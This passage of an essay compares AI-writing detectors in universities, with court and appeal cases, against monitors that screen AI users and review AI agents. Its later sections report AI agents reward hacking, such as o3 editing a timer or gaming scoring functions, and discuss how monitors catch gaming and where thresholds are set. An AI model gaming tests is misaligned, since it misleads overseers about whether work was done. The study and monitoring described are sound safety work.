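Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a general version for scores. Applied to AI detection, their three conditions are that a score of 30 percent means a 30 percent chance of AI use in each group, that AI users have the same average score in each group, and that non-users do too. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same rate of AI use or prediction is perfect. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no predictions of who will reoffend.

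*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, in which a score can mean the same in every group while the decision thresholds differ between groups to equalise error rates. This method removed the imbalance in error rates from COMPAS, a criminal risk tool, without spoiling its scores. In a university, though, two students with the same estimated probability of having used AI could get different verdicts because one is a better writer, which would be hard to defend at a hearing.

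Limiting a detector's false positives is more practical than making its flags equally strong evidence in every skill group. Equally strong evidence would require knowing how common AI use is in each group, and nobody knows how many top students use AI. Measuring the false-positive rate requires only samples of honest work. A university can therefore cap that rate for every skill group it can measure, and tell the tribunal that the same flag may be weaker evidence against a student from a group in which cheating is rare.

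## What should a university do when a detector flags a student?

A university should treat a flag as a reason to find out how the student did the work. It should punish her only if it can show that she used AI in a way the rules forbade, and only after she has had a chance to answer the evidence. In several recent cases, universities in effect left students to prove their innocence, sometimes months after they wrote the work. Other universities have switched their detectors off, but that doesn't stop a lecturer from suspecting a student whose work seems too good.

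### From error rates to students

Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1 percent when it launched its AI detector in 2023. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) calculates that, at this rate, the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. Other published rates are lower, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

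| Claimed false-positive rate | False flags among 75,000 honest papers | Chance that an honest student gets at least one flag in 40 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Turnitin at launch) | 750 | 33% |
| 0.51% (Turnitin white paper) | About 380 | 18% |
| 0.0041% (Pangram 4) | About 3 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that errors strike at random and not repeatedly at the same students.

AI use has become common. University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) takes its headline figure from a company whose plagiarism software many universities use. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of papers that involve AI and 1 percent of those that don't. If half of all papers involve AI, it makes 80 correct flags for every false one. If only 5 percent do, it makes about four correct flags for every false one. But as AI use spreads, a correct flag becomes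 weaker evidence of misconduct, because the student may have been allowed to use AI and may have disclosed it.

Many universities have stopped using AI detectors. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the tool's unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. Curtin University in Western Australia chose to switch off the same tool from January 2026, according to CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*. Some of the research Waterloo cites dates from 2023, and the best detectors have improved greatly since.

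*Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, urges universities to redesign assessment rather than invest mainly in detection. Better detectors don't fully answer that argument. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* quotes the regulator's view that detecting AI use "with certainty" is "all but impossible". That is true, but a university can discipline a student without certainty if it has enough evidence to meet its standard of proof. A detector's percentage on its own gives the student almost nothing to answer.

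### Thousands of referrals at one university

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents at Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them for AI use. The university calls these figures substantially overstated. It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI.

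The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 90 percent of referrals concerned AI, half of the confirmed breaches would have to come from the other 10 percent, so ACU could have confirmed at most 20 percent of all referrals. With 25 percent dismissed, more than half would have been neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either the 90 percent figure is too high or many cases that began as AI allegations ended as something else.

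A detector report attributed 84 percent of one paramedic student's essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent the same essay without the highlighting. The student had to answer with dozens of pages of material. ACU's integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

ACU told Bergin that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She believes this is partly why she missed out on a job.

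ACU scrapped the detector in March 2025, but students kept complaining about accusations. In September, one asked online how else they were supposed to write down a patient's heart rate.

Other universities pursue far fewer cases. Imperial College London's *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases* lists 14 for 2024/25, and the college found 12 of them proven. Differences this large probably reflect how readily staff refer students more than how often students cheat. A university that refers thousands of students should expect to investigate many of those cases badly.

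### Work that seemed too good

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, wrote a history essay in 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100 percent, and his professor gave it a zero. Newsday reports that the essay was also described as "too advanced" for a first-year student. In his lawsuit, Newby attributed the polish to hours spent with tutors refining his essays sentence by sentence, according to The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*.

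Besides the score, Adelphi had the professor's report that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing aid. Newby denied using it to write the essay. His parents ran the text through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0 percent chance of being AI-written.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, state judge Marber (2026) annulled Adelphi's finding that Newby was responsible as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". After the finding, Newby's professor had emailed him, saying he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision and encouraging Newby to object. In Marber's view, that email undermined the whole charge. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored his parents' results and let the official who issued the finding decide the appeal.

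The parents' results were weak evidence, since some detectors miss a lot of AI text and families will naturally submit the results that clear their child. Adelphi could have explained this, but it made the mistake of giving no answer.

The University of Minnesota, by contrast, expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics who already held a doctorate in economics, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*. Four graders suspected that he had used AI in an exam that forbade it, and one of them put the questions to an AI program and got similar answers. His adviser thought the evidence inconclusive and called him "the best-read student" he had encountered, TechStory reports.

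Yang chose a formal hearing, with an advocate and cross-examination. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel had an AI-probability score but did not rely on detector evidence. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. It unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the decision in February 2026.

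Neither court decided for itself whether the student had used AI. Marber asked whether Adelphi had a rational basis and had followed its own rules. The Minnesota judges asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision and whether the hearing was fair. A student who sues therefore has to show that the university handled the case badly, rather than that she wrote the work.

That makes the university's standard of proof very important, and "more likely than not" is a low standard for an expulsion. A panel can meet it while believing there is a 40 percent chance that the student is innocent. The flag in the earlier example, from a detector that is right four times for every mistake, would meet it with no other evidence. FIDE equates its standard with at least 99 percent confidence. A university could reasonably rely on "more likely than not" to send a student to a workshop, as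 Adelphi did, but it should be much surer before it expels one. The panel also needed evidence that the graders could recognise AI prose, because the few experts who do so almost perfectly are not typical of academics.

Suspicion of Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur in the Yale School of Management's executive MBA program, began with an unusually good exam. He says he was on track to finish first in his class. In June 2024 a teaching assistant noted that his four-hour exam was "one of the highest scoring" and ran to 30 pages when almost all the others were under 20, according to the ruling excerpted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* (2025). Yale Daily News (2025) reports that the professor then ran part of the exam through GPTZero, which gave three answers high scores for likely AI use.

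The professor also found that one of Rignol's answers overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol did relatively poorly on the question where AI was least helpful. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that his was the only one of 72 exams to be flagged.

These observations need a baseline, because people who have taken the same course will give overlapping answers to the same question, and most students do worse on one question than on the others. Yale could have supplied one by putting the other high-scoring exams through the same checks, which would also have reduced the selection problem familiar from chess.

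Yale asked Rignol several times from July onward for the Word file behind his PDF, but he explained only at his hearing in November that he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file after the hearing but declined to come back with his laptop the same day. That evening the Honor Committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming". Later that month it found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F, largely because his answers resembled ChatGPT's, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2025).

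Rignol argues that such a long suspension gives accused students a reason to confess falsely. His argument is reasonable, although he hurt his own position by not answering a simple question for months, as one judge has said. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to reinstate him in time to graduate with his class, because he had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide the accusation itself, and in August 2026 the case was apparently still far from trial.

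### Drafts, files and earlier work

In England and Wales, students can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA) once their university has rejected their appeal. Under the OIA's *Casework note*, the university must prove its case on the balance of probability, even when the detector score is high. FIDE, by contrast, shifts the burden of proof to the player when their z-score passes its threshold. The OIA also expects universities to show students the software's report and all the other evidence before any meeting.

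The OIA also recommends asking students for notes and drafts. Universities repeatedly mishandled such evidence in the OIA's first six AI case summaries, which Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* dates to July 2025. One postgraduate's essay had a high Turnitin score and references that didn't exist. The student blamed muddled notes and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the university upheld the charge without showing why it found this unpersuasive, then agreed to reconsider.

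Invented references are stronger evidence of AI use than a detector score, because chatbots are known to make up sources, while a careless student usually garbles a real one. They are also a fault no matter who produced them, so a university that can't prove AI use can still mark the essay down for citing works that don't exist.

Drafts mostly help students who work in the expected way. A student who writes by hand, moves between programs, or composes in her head and then types a nearly finished text leaves a version history that looks like copying. Yale's long confusion over a Word file is a small example of what happens when investigators assume everyone uses the same tools. Good drafts should therefore count in a student's favor more than missing drafts count against her, unless she would normally have drafts.

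Investigators can also compare the disputed essay with the student's earlier work. This method is the most likely to wrong a student who has improved, because her old essays no longer show how well she can write. The OIA recommends a modest but useful remedy, which is for the university to tell her which pieces it is using so that she can explain what she did differently.

One university failed to do this for a student with autism. Its detector had flagged the student's essay, and the panel compared the essay with other work that it had not fully shared. The student had submitted planning notes and pointed out that the software had also flagged an earlier essay that the university accepted as honest. That earlier false flag should have made the new one less convincing. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

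### Asking the student to explain

In one of the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) cases, a university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination about submitted work, after Turnitin flagged the student's coursework. The university decided that the student didn't understand the coursework well enough and gave it a zero. The student blamed the long gap between submission and viva. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and had relied on the viva alone. The examiners had tested the student's knowledge of the subject but didn't ask how the student did the assignment.

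How much a failed viva proves depends on how often honest authors fail one, and the OIA's guidance gives no figure for that. If, for example, 80 percent of students who handed in a chatbot's essay would fail, and 20 percent of honest authors would, a failure multiplies the odds of AI use by four. If the flag alone made the odds about 4 to 1, a failure raises them to about 16 to 1, while a pass lowers them to roughly even. But if a three-month delay and severe nerves raise an honest student's chance of failing to 50 percent, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

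Students are likely to be nervous in a viva about a flagged essay. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey on the emotional effects of formal investigations. A student who is anxious or answering in a second language may know her essay well and still explain it badly. Universities could measure this problem by asking volunteers to write essays under supervision, then holding vivas with some of them after a week and others after three months.

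The questions a panel asks also matter. According to UMSU, the student union, one student's hearing at the University of Melbourne lasted about five minutes, and the panel asked only whether there was any reason the student's writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university withdrew the allegation the following week. An honest student can't answer that question without knowing how the software works, but she could probably say why she dropped an argument or where she found an example.

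The university should record its conversation with the student. In another case, a university claimed that a student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only described using Google to look up synonyms. It told the university to reconsider the AI charge, though it let a separate finding of collusion stand.

Vivas do produce real admissions. One student told examiners they had used AI to help with a dissertation, which they had not declared on the required form. The university also considered draft notes and written and oral responses before giving a mark of zero, and the OIA found that reasonable. The student was disappointed to get no credit for being honest, and universities that want candour might consider giving credit for it.

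All these vivas treat understanding as evidence of where the work came from. That evidence can mislead in both directions, since a student can study a chatbot's essay until she can defend it, and an honest author can forget what she wrote. The 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submission, but doesn't use it to infer where the work came from. Authors may use AI, so one who understands a proof that an AI found meets this requirement. The programme committee requires the video because, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

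A university could copy this wherever it wants to teach understanding, by marking the explanation instead of using it as evidence in a misconduct case. A video also lets a nervous speaker try again, but nobody can ask her a follow-up question, and she may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote.

### Recording everything, or writing worse

A student who fears a false accusation can record her screen whenever she writes. A recording of six hours of hesitation and rewriting is hard to fake and much better evidence than a few saved drafts, although it won't show a chatbot on a second device. It may also capture private messages, and some people write badly when they feel watched. If many students do this, investigators may come to expect a recording from everyone, which would hurt students who never imagined that anyone would doubt them.

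She can also try to look less like a machine by cutting good phrases or leaving in a few mistakes. An excellent writer who does this gives up marks to avoid a false accusation. It may not work, since early detectors were more likely to flag essays written in simpler words. Running an honest essay through a "humanizer" is worse, because the essay then does contain AI wording.

Universities can weaken these incentives by publishing in advance what they will ask a flagged student for and by accepting more than one kind of answer. They should also ask within days, while she still has her files and remembers what she was thinking. ACU told one student that ten weeks was well within the time allowed for issuing an allegation.

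### Detectors or different assessments

The best argument for keeping detectors is that honest students lose out when others cheat freely. Take-home essays are also worth protecting, since nobody can do a month's research in an exam hall, and redesigning a degree takes years. The strongest commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary honest prose, and lecturers without software will still suspect students on a hunch. At Yale, the suspicion arose before anyone used a detector, and the Minnesota panel didn't use one. A detector's error rate can at least be measured, and a university that switches its detector off may only be left relying on hunches whose error rate is unknown.

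The case for redesigning assessments is that it removes the question of who wrote the work, at least for the assessments that matter most. Times Higher Education's *Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'* reports on a paper that recommends essays written under supervision, random questions in oral assessments, and tutors signing off laboratory work as students do it. TEQSA suggests, as one option, securing assessment at several connected points across a degree, so that not every assignment has to be secured. The University of Sydney has adopted a "two-lane" system that secures some assessments and lets students use AI in others.

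Regular supervised writing would help exceptional students in particular. A student who has written three good essays under supervision has recent work to compare with the flagged essay, and a detector's score can't easily outweigh that evidence. Students who improve late would have regular chances to update their samples.

But supervised assessment can also be unfair. needednowlt, a newsletter on education, objects that timed, invigilated exams exclude countless students and that secure tasks have limited validity. Newby is the sort of student such exams can fail. He wrote his essay slowly, with a tutor at his side, and a two-hour exam would have cleared him of using AI but hidden what he could do. Extra time and a choice between writing and speaking would remove some of that unfairness, but they would make assessment take longer. Even a 15-minute oral for each of 200 students takes 50 hours.

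Most universities will need both supervised work and detectors. They can base the grades that decide whether someone passes a degree on supervised work, and use detectors only for take-home work with clear rules on AI. For take-home work, they could talk briefly with every flagged student and a random tenth of the class, so that an invitation would not amount to an accusation. The random group would also give examiners a rough idea of how students ordinarily talk about their essays, although some of those students will have used AI too.

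## What follows for monitors that watch AI users and AI agents?

Monitors that screen AI users sometimes block honest experts, because expert work and dangerous work can require the same knowledge. More accurate filters remove only some of these errors, so companies also need to let professionals show who they are and what they are working on. Monitors that review AI agents have a great advantage because a reviewer can read the agent's log and run it again. The publications on these monitors discussed below do not compare them with chess, so those parallels are inferences.

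### Filters that stop expert questions

A misuse filter usually relies on a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers on harmless exam questions. They wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test.

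Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors and resisted attacks as well as smaller ones did. The paper therefore attributes the errors on hard chemistry mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, which should improve.

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four systems by how often they refused real requests in their first week of use, and calls the final version's rate acceptable. But few real requests involve expert-level chemistry, so a low overall rate could hide a high rate for experts. A university's low overall rate of false AI accusations could likewise hide a high rate for its top writers.

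The successor also works in two stages, first a simple test on the main model's internal activity and then a more elaborate set of classifiers. Regan's chess procedure is similar, with a fast screening before the full test. In both, some false alarms are acceptable in the first stage as long as nobody treats its result as a verdict.

### Blocks that are not mistakes

A better classifier can learn to recognize a harmless exam question, but it can't determine from a request to break into a computer system whether the system's owner agreed to the test. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful for both good and harm. Penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, is classed as high-risk dual use. The filter deliberately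 blocks it because only the context distinguishes legitimate requests from harmful ones.

The filter also blocks many requests that are close to the boundary but probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". When someone asks Fable 5 to look for software flaws, the difficulty of finding them is itself a reason to block. The model is allowed to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but Anthropic aims to stop it from finding those that typically only top security experts could identify. Anthropic set this cutoff at the level of expert security researchers, whereas a chess champion comes close to the cutoff in chess as a side effect of playing well.

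Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. Virology is within that scope, so blocking a virologist who is developing a vaccine does not count as a false positive. A classifier could have a very low false-positive rate by this definition and still block every honest virologist.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in its tests.

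Most of that benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professionals probably make up a larger share of the people it stops than before. If professionals accounted for 100 of every 1,000 blocks before the update, and all 100 remained, they would account for two thirds of the 150 left.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

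When Fable 5's filter fires, a less capable model normally answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this "fallback" happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average at launch. As of the latest version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered.

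This is a much milder consequence than a closed account, so a low threshold is easier to defend. A patient asking about a blood test may hardly notice the difference, but a drug designer loses the abilities she chose the model for. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

A professional whose legitimate biology request is blocked may also have to pay for it. Anthropic charges for biology requests even when the filter stops them before any answer appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The company says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but her request does not count as a false positive, so a low rate does not mean that requests like hers are rarely blocked. She may also not know what caused the block, since the filter checks files and search results that the model reads as well.

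### Verified access for professionals

Companies can reduce this problem by checking who the user is. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, describes how Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher for wider access that afternoon, when the work was the same but the company knew who was doing it.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels.

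| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |
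| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | – |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments | – |

The evidence that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks for is mostly about credentials. Individuals provide a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with security certificates and show recent work.

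These rules suit established experts better than new ones. A brilliant self-taught researcher who works alone can get Defense Access but cannot apply for permission to develop exploits, however good her record. She is like the chess junior whose rating lags behind her strength. It would help to let individuals apply for more access based on flaws they have already found and responsibly reported, with closer monitoring at first.

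Approved users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme and has people review automated safety flags, although some organisations are exempt. For Fable 5 and similarly capable models, it announced at launch that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, log every time an employee looked at it, and then delete the traffic in almost all cases. The company expects these records to help it find false positives as well as attacks. They could also be process evidence for an honest user, if someone reads them with her explanation in mind.

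OpenAI limits its biology programme to research that an institution has authorised. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for using the vetting that research institutions already do, and compares its approach to that of banks, which verify customers and then monitor their transactions. Both steps are needed because identity checks would miss gradual misuse and monitoring could not establish who was responsible.

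### How a blocked or banned user can appeal

The route depends on what went wrong:

- An ordinary Fable 5 user can report a wrong block through a feedback button.
- A member of the cyber programme can fill in a form for suspected false positives, and staff review the specific block, according to an approval email from Anthropic (2026).
- An applicant whom the programme rejects can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.
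- Someone whose account Anthropic has closed can log in and submit an appeal to its Safeguards team, as Anthropic explains.

OpenAI asks approved users to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. In each case the company that imposed the restriction also reviews it, as on private chess sites. An outside reviewer would matter most for closed accounts, because wrongly closing an account harms the user far more than giving them one weaker answer.

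### When scientists look like weapons developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another built an atlas of venom toxins as part of a search for painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that anyone intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, and chose caution because the consequences of missing a real threat could be severe.

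Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that studying these pathogens "is not suspicious on its own" because they are current threats to public health. He would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence. A classifier that sees one request has little of this evidence.

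The scientists had also used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, and the company says this is why it imposed the bans in the two toxin cases. That was a firmer basis for a ban than a guess about intent. Similarly, chess officials can penalise a player for carrying a phone without finding that she used an engine. But hiding one's location is weak evidence of a weapons programme because, as Koblentz points out, scientists may just want the best tools for their careers. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions, which limits the harm if its suspicions are wrong.

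The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Although this group was selected for suspicion, most of the roughly 35 research efforts the company found were ordinary civilian science and apparently harmless.

Technical skill is a poor way to identify dangerous cases. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic concluded that skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors, but "orchestration" does. AI now supplies much of the skill, so a weak hacker can produce expert work. But the study included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it cannot show how attackers differ from honest experts.

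### Did the agent solve the task or game the test?

When an AI agent gets an unusually high score, it may have solved the task, or it may have found a way to score well without solving it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster might instead change the timer that measures its speed.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the test in 0.7 percent of runs across HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, although METR says it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 did this more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run.

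METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to get around. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. The base rate therefore depends heavily on the test, so a reviewer cannot apply one figure for a model in every setting.

Telling a model not to game a test does not always stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, reports how often a model gamed a test under differently worded prompts. The model did so 80 percent of the time with the original prompt and 95 percent of the time when the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

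*EvilGenie* (2025) compared three ways of catching such behaviour in programming tasks: tests the agent had not seen, a language model that judged the solution, and a check for edits to the test files. It also used human review. The language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests added very little.

Ambiguous cases are a bigger problem for exceptional work. An agent that notices a slow calculation is unnecessary and skips it may have found the cleverest solution or gone against what the test's designer wanted. The designer has to decide which, preferably by stating the rules before the agent starts.

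### Why surprise is a weaker signal than it was

A result that seems "too good to be true" is suspicious only if honest success is less likely than gaming. Suppose an agent games a test in 1 percent of runs and always gets full marks when it does. If it honestly solves the task in 0.1 percent of the other runs, the odds are about 10 to 1 that full marks came from gaming. If a newer model games the test equally often but honestly solves the task in 30 percent of the other runs, the odds are about 30 to 1 that full marks came from honest work.

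Models have improved this quickly in some fields. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its most capable models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell, without explicit training for the task. Claude Mythos 5 also worked largely autonomously for over a week to build a genomics model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. A reviewer who relied on the previous year's baseline might have dismissed either result as a mistake. Officials make the same error when they judge a chess junior by an old rating, but a model's abilities can change much more between versions.

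High scores don't become trustworthy just because models are better. If the agent in the example games 30 percent of runs, roughly the rate on RE-Bench, and honestly solves 30 percent of the rest, the odds are still about 1.4 to 1 that a perfect score came from gaming, so the score alone is almost no help in telling gamed runs from honest ones.

Reviewers can ask whether the agent had access to the scoring code and whether its result holds up under independent checks. One of Mythos 5's hypotheses, about a protein in *E. coli*, gained support when a laboratory working independently on the same problem reached the same hypothesis. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, however unlikely it seemed beforehand, as long as the formal statement matches the problem.

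### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

A reviewer can rerun an agent, whereas a chess player can't repeat a game with the same knowledge and in the same state of mind. But the reviewer should first close any loophole that lets the agent game the task. o3 gamed every run of one task, so simply repeating it would have produced the same behaviour and seemed to confirm the original score. Repeated runs are very informative once the loophole is closed, because an agent that can honestly solve a task in 30 percent of runs would fail ten independent runs in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

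Agents also leave logs of the commands they ran and the files they changed. Chess officials and universities rarely have such a complete record, and many of their disputes arise because they lack one. When logs are available, reviewers can seldom justify deciding a case based on the score.

A wrongly suspected AI agent does not have a career or reputation to lose in the way a chess player does. But a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, and it can delay a user's work or cast doubt on the developers' honest result. These harms justify some care, but a reviewer can still reasonably examine every striking score, whereas it would be oppressive for officials to search every winning chess player. The comparison with chess fits AI users much better, because a wrongly banned scientist may lose work and standing.

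The base rate of misuse is even less certain than that of cheating in chess. Regan has millions of almost certainly honest moves from supervised games, but an AI company cannot easily verify the purpose of its users' requests. Ban counts are as imperfect a measure of misuse as closed accounts are of cheating in chess.

### How review capacity and the cost of a miss set the threshold

A missed attacker could do far more damage than a missed chess cheat, who may take a prize from an honest player. The larger possible loss justifies a lower threshold for flagging, but only as low as reviewers can keep up with.

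Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, and ten of them are dangerous. The monitor's scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and dangerous ones score four standard deviations higher on average. Each human review costs $50.

| Threshold (z-score) | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous ones caught, out of 10 | Review cost per extra catch, compared with the row above |
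|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 32 | 5.0 | – |
| 3.29 | 500 | 7.6 | $9,000 |
| 3.00 | 1,350 | 8.4 | $53,000 |
| 2.00 | 22,750 | 9.8 | $790,000 |

If a miss costs $5,000, about the size of a chess prize, the company should stay at 4.00. If it costs $10 million, even the last row is worth paying for. But a team that can review only about 500 conversations a day cannot go below 3.29, whatever a miss costs. To catch more, the company must hire reviewers, improve the monitor or let software act without review.

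Automatic fallback is one way to do the last of these, and it shifts much of the burden from the company to its users. The table leaves out the burden on users. If each wrongly flagged scientist loses a day's work, the best threshold is higher than one based only on the cost of review.

At 3.29, more than 98 percent of the flagged conversations are harmless, because harmful conversations are so rare. A flag at that level can justify a closer look or a temporary switch to a weaker model, but not closing an account, which should require evidence about the particular user and a chance for her to answer it.
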